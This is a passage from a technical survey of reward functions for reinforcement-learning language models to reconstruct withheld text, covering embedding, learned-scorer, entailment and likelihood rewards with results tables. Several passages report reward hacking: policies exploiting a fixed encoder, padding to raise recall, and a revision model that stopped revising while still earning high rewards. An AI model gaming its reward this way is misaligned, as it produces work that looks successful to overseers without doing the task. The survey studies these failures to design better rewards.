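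*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to ordinary documents. Its method, REFINE, is for fast-weight models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of storing every token. Next-token training always supplies the true preceding text, so it never tests whether the model can use that memory to generate several tokens in a row, continuing from its own output.

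REFINE divides a document into eight chunks and picks a position in each, favouring places where the model is uncertain about the next token. The policy writes five tokens from each position, without a reasoning trace. The reward compares the final-layer vectors, or hidden states, of the written tokens with those of the true ones:

reward = (1/k) × Σ cos(h_written(j), h_true(j)), for j = 1 to k

The value of k is normally 5. The vectors come from the policy itself rather than a separate encoder, so the standard of comparison can shift as the policy changes. A policy could in principle raise its reward by making all its hidden states more alike. REFINE also continues ordinary next-token training, weighted five times as heavily as the reward, which should work against this. The average reward stayed stable during training.

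Matching position by position also makes the reward sensitive to wording. The attempt "enjoyed every minute of it" scored 0.96 against the document's "loved every minute of it". But against "screen washer fluid are", the nonsensical "screen washer software are" scored 0.92 and "screen washer fluids" only 0.82. The nonsensical attempt has "are" in the right position, while the better one ends before it.

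The policy normally writes only one attempt at each position, and GRPO compares attempts from different positions in the same document. An attempt can therefore get a positive advantage because its gap was easy. Comparing several attempts at the same gap would avoid this problem.

The table shows average scores on 12 tasks from LongBench, a set of tests on long documents. The first round of training used 200 million tokens of general text. In the test-time rows, the model also trained briefly on each prompt before answering it.

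| Training | LaCT-760M | DeltaNet-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Next-token only | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Next-token only, at least as much compute as REFINE | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| REFINE, exact-match reward | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| REFINE, cosine reward | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| REFINE with cosine, then next-token at test time | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| REFINE with cosine, then cosine at test time | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| REFINE with cosine, then exact match at test time | 18.0 | 17.9 |

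REFINE clearly beats next-token training on the same data, but each step takes 11 to 23 times as long. When both methods use the same amount of compute, REFINE's lead on DeltaNet shrinks to 0.2 points, though it still leads by 2.2 points on LaCT.

The choice of reward made less difference. Exact match here means the share of the five positions with the right token, so a partly correct attempt gets partial reward. Cosine similarity did slightly better in the first round, and exact match did slightly better at test time, by 18.0 to 17.5 on LaCT. Hwang and colleagues had expected exact match to suit test-time training, where the model must memorize the details of one prompt, and cosine similarity to suit general learning. The results fit that view, but the gaps are half a point or less.

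The average reward and its spread both shrank as attempts grew longer, and LongBench scores rose as k increased to 5 but fell at 7. This suggests the reward would work poorly on whole paragraphs, where a single extra word can put every later token out of position. A passage-level vector would avoid that misalignment, as would BERTScore, which can match tokens in any position.

### PrefBERT learns to score

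Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, replace the fixed similarity formula with a trained one. Their scorer, PrefBERT, is an encoder with 150 million parameters. It reads the reference answer and the attempt as one string, with a separator between them, and produces a single vector h for the pair. The score is

score = σ(w · h + b)

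where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained PrefBERT on about 19,000 pairs of answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to the same range, by minimizing the squared error.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on nearly 30,000 prompts, including questions from Reddit and general instructions. Each run used one reward: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, or a 3-billion-parameter reward model that never saw the reference. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy:

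| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Humans gave 4 or 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| SFT on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |

PrefBERT did best with the human raters. Its average of 3.36 may be too low, because the paper gives it 3.5 or more on each of the three datasets. The reward model's policy wrote very long answers that GPT-4 rated highly but people disliked. BERTScore did little to improve human ratings of the 3B model, and it lowered GPT-4's rating of a 1.5B policy from 3.21 to 2.47.

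However, these ratings measure the quality of an answer, and some of the references were casual or mistaken Reddit posts. A policy that moved closer to a poor reference would have earned a higher BERTScore but lower ratings. In reconstruction, the withheld text is the target whether or not it is well written, so training with PrefBERT could reward the wrong features. The policy trained with PrefBERT used Markdown formatting in 81% of answers, up from 29% before training. The raters often found structured answers more readable, but bullet points would be out of place in a reconstructed news paragraph.

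I'd class PrefBERT by how it compares the texts.

 

With cosine similarity, the encoder compresses each text into a vector before the two are compared. BERTScore keeps more detail but also encodes the texts separately. PrefBERT processes both texts together, so it can relate "approved" in one directly to "rejected" in the other, and it produces one vector for the pair. It is a small judge built from an encoder. However, it scores quality rather than whether two passages mean the same thing, and its training doesn't guarantee that it would penalize attempt B. A developer could instead train the same design on pairs like those in *PAWS*.

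### How a policy can exploit an encoder

There is little direct evidence of policies exploiting a fixed encoder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report one case, with an encoder that handles both Tibetan and Chinese. They added a simple check on which scripts appear in the output, to stop the policy from raising its similarity score by mixing the two languages. Without the check, the policy often mixed them. But that run, which combined the embedding reward with BLEU, ended with a similarity of only 0.23. Mixing languages doesn't seem to have raised the score, so the run may reflect unstable training more than a successful exploit.

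In the PrefBERT experiments, the 3B policy's reward rose by about 0.25 during training on BERTScore, but its human rating barely moved and its GPT-4 rating fell. The raters found its answers generic, with stock definitions where the prompt had asked for a classification. These answers resemble attempt C.

Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a model to play film characters, using BERTScore as one of four rewards. Raising BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, with the other three at 1.0, lowered the ratings for visual grounding, fit to character and natural dialogue. They attribute the drop to surface-level matching, but the effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, and random variation between runs could account for some of it.

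BERTScore's recall also shares the weakness of word recall, so a policy trained on it alone would have reason to pad its attempts.

### Checks for contradictions and names

One fix is to retrain the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on sentences that a language model wrote to contrast plain, negated and hedged claims. This training targets B's reversal, but catching wrong names and numbers would need separate training examples.

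Another option is to add an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions should separate the three attempts. Attempt B contradicts the withheld sentence. Attempt C follows from the withheld sentence, but not the reverse. Attempt A and the withheld sentence follow from each other, provided the model knows that the regulators are the committee. It may need the rest of the article to know this.

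In practice, an entailment model may not work reliably on every style of text. In Frias's tests, one ranked harmful changes and faithful rewrites correctly 83% of the time on one set of texts but only 53% on another from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50%. The second set was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%. Still, a policy's writing changes throughout training, so a check that works on only one style of text is a risky reward.

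Entity matching compares the names and similar items in the two texts. It detects a wrong name but not two swapped names, and it does not distinguish "approved" from "rejected".

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, combine all three signals to train a model that describes images:

S = 0.6 × cosine + 0.28 × entailment + 0.12 × entity F1

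An attempt earns +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during training. If the entailment score is 0 for a contradiction and 1 for full agreement, a contradictory attempt can reach at most 0.72, which could exceed the threshold early in training but not later. A paraphrase with a cosine of only 0.7 would reach 0.82 if it got full marks on the other two checks. The mixture can therefore rank A above B even when cosine alone does not, as long as the entailment model is right.

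The reward alone did little where the policy lacked the necessary knowledge. On chest X-ray reports, it raised BLEU-1, which measures the share of matching words, from 0.116 to 0.118. The full method reached 0.334. It also gave hard examples extra weight and used a curriculum that first showed the policy most of each correct answer, then gradually withdrew it. Yan and colleagues chose the weights in the mixture using BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and two other caption scores, so we can't tell from their results how many contradictions the entailment check caught.

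## How can the policy's own probability of the withheld text serve as a reward?

A likelihood reward measures the probability the policy assigns to the true passage after reasoning about the gap. It doesn't require a second model or a reconstruction to grade. An entailment check, by comparison, catches a reversal of meaning only if a second model detects it.

### Scoring a trace in one pass

A language model can score an existing text much faster than it can write one, because it writes one token at a time. After the policy has written its reasoning trace, a program inserts the withheld text where the attempt would have gone and runs the model once over the whole sequence. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the program records the probability of the token that actually comes next. *NOVER* (2025), which applies the idea to ordinary question-and-answer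 data, reports that this scoring takes about 5% of training time.

Pasting text after the trace can create tokens that the policy would never have produced there. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that a model may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever follows it. They therefore end the trace one character early, where no token in the standard vocabularies can span the cut. A version that cut at the full tag trained less stably and performed worse.

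The scorer can be the policy itself or a copy of it. Gurung and Lapata use a frozen copy, but *NOVER* argues that a frozen scorer matches the policy less well as the policy improves. It instead updates the scorer gradually, replacing it every 100 steps with a mix of 90% old scorer and 10% current policy. The withheld text is still the standard in each case, so Yang and colleagues class such rewards as reference-dependent and distinguish them from rewards for a model's confidence in its own answers.

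### From token probabilities to one number

Let T be the number of tokens in the withheld text, and let p_t be the probability of its t-th token, given the context, the trace and the true tokens before it. The main candidates for a reward, with natural logarithms throughout, are:

sequence probability P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

log-probability = log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

average log-probability = (log P) ÷ T

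perplexity = exp(−(log P) ÷ T), where lower is better

mean token probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) ÷ T

Suppose the policy writes three traces for the committee sentence. The rejection trace concludes that the committee will probably say no because of consumer costs. The approval trace predicts a yes. The drafting trace also predicts a yes, but it writes out attempt B in full ("The committee approved the merger because it would lower prices"), so the policy now expects those words. With one token per word, the probabilities might look like this:

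| Trace | The | committee | rejected | the | merger | because | it | would | raise | prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Drafting | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

These invented figures give the following rewards:

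| Reward | Rejection | Approval | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0029 | 0.00007 | 0.0014 |
| Log-probability | −5.8 | −9.5 | −6.6 |
| Average log-probability | −0.58 | −0.95 | −0.66 |
| Perplexity | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Mean token probability | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The first four rows rank the traces identically because, for a given passage, each is a rescaling of P. The rejection trace ranks first in them, but only narrowly. If "rejected" and "raise" had each had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.05 under the drafting trace, that trace would have ranked first in every row. It already ranks first by mean token probability.

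Dividing by T makes no difference under GRPO, since T is the same for every trace in a group and GRPO cancels constant factors. Under RLOO, the plain log-probability gives long passages larger updates than short ones.

### Sequence probability and its limits

Zhou and colleagues derive their method, VeriFree, from exact match. Suppose the policy did write an attempt after each trace and earned 1 for reproducing the reference exactly. Its expected reward would be P, the chance of writing the reference. If P is 0.3, sampling an attempt returns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, whereas calculating P returns 0.3 every time. The expected reward is the same, but Zhou and colleagues prove that calculating P never makes the updates noisier and usually makes them less noisy.

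The training set had about 61,000 questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers. The two methods tied for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Scoring other correct forms of each answer as well, such as a decimal for a fraction, improved results only slightly.

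But if a passage has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, P is about 10⁻⁶⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. All the traces then get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. The log-probability avoids this problem because it is about −139.

The method would fail even with exact arithmetic. If two traces give the withheld text average per-token log-probabilities that differ by only 0.05, their values of P differ by a factor of about 22,000 over 200 tokens. In a group of eight, GRPO would typically give the best trace an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, however good the second-best trace was. Under RLOO, the updates would be around 10⁻⁶⁰ in size. Kwiatkowski and colleagues confirm that training with sequence probability as the reward fails on long answers.

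For short answers, their results suggest that the choice of formula has little effect on accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring only the final answer:

| Training | Correct, most likely answer | Correct, sampled answer | Perplexity of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Exact match on a sampled answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
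| Sequence probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| SFT without a trace | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

The differences in perplexity arise because the rewards penalize low probabilities differently. If the probability of the true answer falls from 0.01 to almost zero, the sequence-probability reward drops by only 0.01, but the log-probability reward can drop without limit. A policy trained on log-probability therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This makes its randomly sampled answers worse, because it picks less likely candidates more often.

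### Averaging instead of multiplying

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities because their product is too sensitive to single words. If four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, where the last is low because the author chose a synonym of the word the policy expected, the arithmetic mean is about 0.68. The geometric mean, which is 1 divided by the perplexity, is about 0.29. If another reasoning trace raised the last probability to 0.05, the arithmetic mean would increase by only 0.01, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.44. A reward based on logarithms can therefore depend heavily on a word choice that reasoning could not predict.

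In Yu and colleagues' ablation, replacing the mean with the sequence likelihood cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Answer length may explain why this seems to conflict with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results. Their reference answers were short, while Yu and colleagues set no limit on length, and a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one improbable token.

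Yu and colleagues also had human annotators mark sampled responses as right or wrong, then measured how often each method scored a correct response above an incorrect one to the same prompt. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a purpose-trained checking model 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Mean token probability scored higher than both, even when the scoring model had only half a billion parameters. The test used 50 general prompts and measured whether answers were correct, so it provides little evidence about whole passages.

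The arithmetic mean tolerates synonyms because it tolerates any improbable word, including one that reverses the meaning. The drafting trace scores 0.76 because eight expected words outweigh two that contradict its prediction. In a 200-token passage, cutting the probability of "rejected" from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the reward by about 0.002.

The full RLPR reward subtracts the score that the reference gets without any trace, then sets negative results to zero:

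reward = max(0, mean with trace − mean without trace)

The subtraction is meant to isolate the contribution of the reasoning, and leaving it out lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. But subtracting the same number from every reward in a GRPO group has no effect by itself. The benefit would have to come from the cut-off at zero, which gives all unhelpful traces the same reward, or from its effect on Yu and colleagues' filter, which drops prompts whose rewards vary too little. The difference may also be partly due to chance.

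### Ranking by perplexity

*NOVER* keeps the logarithms but discards the size of the differences. It first calculates a reasoning perplexity:

reasoning perplexity = exp(−(log P) ÷ (T × N))

N = 1 + log(number of tokens in the trace)

*NOVER* then ranks the traces in the group, so four traces earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For questions with an objectively correct answer, it can instead give 1 to the best trace and 0 to the rest. Extreme perplexities had made training unstable by dominating updates, and ranking prevents this. However, ranking also turns a negligible difference into a full step in rank. Four traces of nearly equal quality always get GRPO advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so noise can determine the whole update.

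The factor N is meant to correct for trace length, but it favours long traces. N is 5.6 for a trace of 100 tokens and 7.0 for one of 400, so the two tie when the longer trace's average log-probability is 25% worse. A separate efficiency reward works against this by crediting each trace for every other trace in the group that is both longer and higher in perplexity.

*NOVER* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.1% to 47.3% across seven tasks, including reasoning, story writing and translation. SFT on the same data reached 38.9%. The comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't separate the effects of the ranking, the length factor and the efficiency reward.

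### Jensen's inequality and the group bound

The rewards so far score each trace by itself. But the policy could write many different traces for the same gap, and its overall probability of the withheld text is the average of P over all of them. Ideally, training would maximize the logarithm of that average, which corresponds to the usual objective of next-token prediction. The log-probability reward maximizes the average of the logarithms instead. Jensen's inequality relates the two. For any curve that bends downwards, as the logarithm does, the average of the curve's values is never more than its value at the average:

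average of log P ≤ log of average P

For the rejection and approval traces, the average of P is 0.0015, whose logarithm is −6.5, while the average of the two logarithms is −7.7. The logarithm of the average and the average of the logarithms are equal only if every trace gives the withheld text the same probability. A single trace that gives the text a probability near zero greatly lowers the average of the logarithms but hardly affects the logarithm of the average.

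Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, build their method, JEPO, on this inequality. Raising the left side raises a guaranteed minimum for the right, which is why they call it a lower bound. They tighten the bound by sampling G traces and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, a calculation known as log-mean-exp:

group reward = log((P₁ + P₂ + … + P_G) ÷ G)

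The expected value of this reward approaches the true log-probability as G grows. Each trace's credit is the reward minus the same quantity calculated from the other traces. In a group of two, the rejection trace gets +3.0 and the approval trace gets −0.7. If each trace's own log-probability were the reward, they would get +3.7 and −3.7. The group bound gives nearly as much credit for a good trace but penalizes a bad one much less, which should make it safer for the policy to try unusual reasoning.

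On MATH, the group version beat the single-trace version and matched reinforcement learning with a symbolic answer checker on held-out problems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when the model gave its most likely answer, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worth it.

Dividing by T now causes a problem, because it happens before the probabilities are averaged. Suppose two traces give geometric mean per-token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 over 200 tokens. Their values of P differ by a factor of about 2,500, so the better trace should dominate the group average. After division by T, the two values are almost the same. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO with this normalization works poorly on long mathematical proofs.

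### The two terms of the gradient

Training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is the gradient. Write π(z) for the probability that the policy produces trace z, and P(z) for the sequence probability after it. The expected log-probability reward is a sum over all possible traces:

J = Σ π(z) × log P(z)

Both factors depend on the parameters, since the same model writes the trace and scores the text. The product rule gives

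∇J = Σ ∇π(z) × log P(z) + Σ π(z) × ∇log P(z)

and, because ∇π(z) = π(z) × ∇log π(z), both sums become averages over traces that the policy samples:

∇J = E[log P(z) × ∇log π(z)] + E[∇log P(z)]

The first is the reinforcement term, which changes how likely the policy is to write each trace, in proportion to the reward. The reward log P(z) is always negative, so on its own it would make every sampled trace less likely. RLOO fixes this by subtracting the average of the other traces' rewards. This doesn't bias the result, because the probabilities of all traces sum to 1, so E[∇log π(z)] is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any constant.

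The second, supervised term is the gradient of SFT on the withheld text, with the trace in the context. A reward from word overlap, a separate encoder or a judge has no such term, because the scorer doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

VeriFree's reward is P, and ∇P = P × ∇log P, so its supervised term has a weight of P instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their example, a trace ends by counting 7 apples when the answer is 6. A supervised term with full weight would still train the model to write "6" after that trace, and so to disregard its own reasoning. Weighting by P makes the update small when the trace leads to a different answer. On a 200-token passage, though, P is so small that every update nearly vanishes.

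The objection applies less to JEPO's group version. Differentiating the group reward gives each trace's supervised gradient a weight of

P(z) ÷ (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_G)

which is the trace's share of the group's total probability. The rejection trace would get 98% of the weight and the approval trace 2%, and because the shares always add up to 1, the supervised term survives on long passages.

*NOVER*, RLPR and Gurung and Lapata's method all drop the supervised term. *NOVER* and RLPR train on the policy's sampled traces and attempts, never on the reference. Tang and colleagues argue that an update without the supervised term pursues the likelihood objective only in part. The policy learns to write traces that help it predict the text, but gets no direct training in using those traces or in the text's content. If the policy has never encountered a name in the passage, its traces may all fail to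 make that name more likely. The reinforcement term would then have nothing to reward, while the supervised term would still train the policy to predict the name.

Dropping the supervised term can also be an advantage, because any rise in likelihood then has to come through what the policy samples. With both terms active, a rise may only mean that the policy is imitating the documents, as it would under SFT.

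In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) tested a log-probability reward with no supervised term. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, their model averaged 36.4%, against 34.6% with a right-or-wrong reward and 31.2% before training. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the two rewards tied at 31.5%. The supervised term may matter least for short answers. Tang and colleagues gave it a weight between 0 and 0.01 on MATH but about 1 on longer answers and proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that on these longer tasks the traces can shrink to almost nothing, so that all the learning comes from the supervised term.

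### Wording still counts

A likelihood reward measures whether a trace makes the exact wording of the withheld text more probable under the policy. The author's phrasing, punctuation and layout all affect the score, so a trace can raise it by guessing the style or drafting likely phrases.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this reward favoured the worse of two reasoning traces. The model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific article in response to reviewers' comments. In one trace it correctly worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, while in the other it gave up. The summed log-probability of the real revision's tokens was higher after the second trace, mainly because the first made the token "2", part of a section number, less likely.

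They found that reasoning typically affects only 2–3% of the tokens in a long reference answer. The rest are function words, synonyms, formatting and facts that the policy can predict anyway. Small fluctuations in these other tokens add up, so as the text gets longer, the signal from the few informative tokens shrinks relative to the noise, in proportion to 1/√T if the fluctuations are independent and 1/T if they are positively correlated. Using log-probabilities adds more noise, because the log-probability of a token that clashes with the policy's style can swing between −4 and −25 while its probability hardly changes.

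Their remedy, called R3, gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between traces:

reward = Σ w_t × clip(p_t), where w_t = exp(ω × σ_t) ÷ Σ exp(ω × σ_k)

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of token t's probability across the group, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. The exponent ω, usually between 1 and 2, controls how sharply the weights differ. The clip function limits each probability to between roughly 0.05 and 0.85, which removes fluctuations in the probabilities of tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible under every trace.

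The weighting is mild. The standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, so with ω = 2 the token whose probability varies most gets at most 2.7 times the weight of one whose probability is constant. If 2% of the tokens are informative, they get at most about 5% of the total weight. The clipping may account for much of the benefit.

In a group containing only the rejection and approval traces, the weighting picks out the right words, because "rejected" and "raise" are the only words whose probabilities differ. If the drafting trace is added, the weighting favors "because" instead, since only that trace contains a draft with the word in it, which makes its probability vary most. With ω = 2, R3 gives the drafting trace 0.68, the rejection trace 0.56 and the approval trace 0.48. Variation between traces shows which tokens a trace has influenced, but the influence may come from the trace's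 wording as much as from its content.

Xu and colleagues compared rewards on four tasks. For paragraph revision and medical questions, the table shows how often the trained model's output beat the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. For contracts it shows a classification score, and for finance it shows accuracy.

| Training | Revision | Medicine | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
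| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 40.8 | 46.7 | 73.4 | – |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with both filters | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

R3 beats the unweighted mean on all four tasks, by 0.3 points in finance, where answers are short, and by 3.5 points in revision. The filters raise scores more than the weighting does on every task. One filter keeps only prompts where the traces make a clear difference to the most variable tokens, and discards over 80% of the revision and medical data.

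None of these formulas evaluates the attempt itself, and the other filter deals with this weakness. Without this filter, the model trained on revision sometimes stopped revising the paragraph and still earned high rewards. Xu and colleagues have a model write yes-or-no requirements for each prompt and check that the reference answer meets them. They discard a group if every attempt fails the same requirement, or if the attempts with the highest R3 rewards meet too few requirements. When they used the same checks to add points to the reward instead, the model again left paragraphs unrevised.

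## Do likelihood rewards teach reasoning when the withheld text is long?

A policy trained with a likelihood reward can get better at predicting long passages without getting better at reasoning, because the supervised term trains it on those passages directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this when they tried the same rewards on short and long answers. Using a frozen scorer and a separate plan removes this direct training, but the policy may then write vague plans that would suit almost any text.

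### The same rewards on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on four datasets. MATH has about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR about 39,000, both with short mathematical answers. NuminaProof has about 50,000 proofs, and Alpaca has about 50,000 general instructions, most with long responses. The researchers compared six rewards: exact match, sequence probability, mean token probability, log-probability, average log-probability and JEPO's group reward. They also compared these with SFT on the answers without a reasoning trace.

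Reasoning helped on short answers. Llama trained with either log-probability or exact-match rewards solved about three times as many MATH problems as Llama trained with SFT, and the table shows a similar gap for the other three combinations of model and dataset.

| Measure | Training | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer correct | Exact match | 55.9% | 28.6% | 38.3% |
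| | Log-probability | 56.8% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| | SFT | 18.3% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Sampled answer correct | Exact match | 55.4% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| | Log-probability | 44.2% | 18.0% | 25.8% |
| Perplexity of the true answer | Exact match | 8.3 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| | Log-probability | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| | SFT | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The log-probability reward gave a lower perplexity than SFT each time, so the traces helped the policy predict the answers better than imitation alone. On sampled answers, it scored 10 to 13 points lower than the exact-match reward. These runs used groups of 32 traces. With groups of four, the size used for long answers, the exact-match reward also scored higher on the most likely answer in three of the four combinations, by less than two points.

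On long answers, the benefit of reasoning disappeared. The next table shows the perplexity of held-out answers, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets. About five tokens in each trace are formatting, so a length of 5 means an empty trace.

| Training | Proofs, Llama | Proofs, Qwen | Alpaca, Llama | Alpaca, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
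| Sequence probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| Average log-probability | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| SFT | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

With the log-probability reward, Qwen's perplexity on proofs fell to the same level as with SFT, while its average reasoning trace shrank from 226 tokens to 5. The sequence-probability reward changed almost nothing on proofs, because the probability of a whole proof is almost zero. It had an effect on Alpaca, probably because the responses are shorter, but it made Llama's predictions worse.

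Another measurement supports this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated the log-probability of each answer from one trace and then from the average probability over 32 traces. By Jensen's inequality, the second estimate should be higher if some traces predict the answer better than others. For Llama trained with log-probability, the estimate rose from −0.79 to −0.68 on MATH but stayed at −1.1124 on proofs, so the few tokens left in those traces made no measurable difference.

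### Why the traces disappeared

The untrained models normally answered without a trace, and they predicted a correct answer better when it came straight after the question than when a trace came in between. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems and found that the true answer tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter traces.

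For proofs, shorter traces do better only within each problem. When all the traces are pooled, longer ones appear to do very slightly better. RLOO compares a trace only with others for the same problem, so training favours short traces from the start.

The process is hard to reverse. Once nearly all the traces in a group are empty, they earn the same reward, so the reinforcement term provides no training signal. The policy also almost never samples a long trace that might help. Only the supervised term still trains the model, and with an empty trace it amounts to supervised fine-tuning.

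On MATH and DeepScaleR, the traces also got shorter at first under the log-probability reward, but then recovered. Qwen's traces on DeepScaleR ended up at 533 tokens, more than twice their length before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference, but don't consider either a full explanation.

One possible explanation is that good long traces take longer to learn, because it is harder to work out which of their tokens helped. Short traces would do better early on, and long ones would catch up later. But sequence probability caused no such dip on the short-answer problems, and if time were the only obstacle, a penalty for short traces should have helped.

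The other is that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while writing a long answer, but an answer of a few tokens leaves no room for this. The researchers suggest testing the idea on answers of intermediate length.

The way the reward is calculated may also contribute. The policy predicts each token of a proof from all the true tokens before it. The opening lines often reveal the method, so a trace that contains the method helps mainly with predicting those lines. The same happens on a small scale in the committee sentence. Once "rejected" has appeared, the policy can predict without a trace that the merger failed and that the reason will be a bad effect. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that reasoning affects very few of the tokens in a long answer.

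### Attempts to keep the traces

Kwiatkowski and colleagues first tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities. They also tried penalizing short traces directly:

penalty = r × min(trace length − threshold, 0)

The threshold ranged from 100 to 500 tokens. They set r to cancel the reward the policy had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 training steps. If cutting 200 tokens had raised the reward by 30, r would be 0.15, and with a threshold of 100, a 20-token trace would lose 12 for being 80 tokens short. The penalty depends only on the trace's length, so the policy can avoid it by adding filler.

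Both penalties kept the traces longer, but the true answers became less probable than without them. A stronger KL penalty or a higher length threshold lowered that probability further.

The third repair was a warm start, meant to get the model used to having a trace before the proof. The researchers had the original Llama model write traces for the proof problems, then trained it to predict each proof after its trace, without training it to write the traces. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the traces still shrank, but they settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity stayed close to SFT's but was no better.

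All these comparisons on long answers rely on likelihood. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't grade any proofs or responses written by the trained models, so we can't tell whether the writing improved. Perplexity is a poor substitute for grading even in their short-answer tests. On MATH, SFT gave Qwen a much lower perplexity than exact match did (2.0 against 8.3), but Qwen got 18% of answers right with SFT and 56% with exact match.

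### Longer training with JEPO

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on long proofs from the same Numina collection. At both sizes, JEPO made held-out proofs more probable than SFT did after the same number of passes over the data, and its likelihood levelled off at a higher value. They estimated JEPO's likelihood from four traces per proof, which tends to understate it, so JEPO's true lead may be larger. The traces tended to be high-level outlines of the proof.

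Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to training. The JEPO runs were about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate (for the 8-billion-parameter model, 128 problems per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower). But the models were also larger, and Tang and colleagues added a small KL penalty and a separate penalty for badly formatted output. Any of these differences could have preserved the traces, and neither paper separates their effects.

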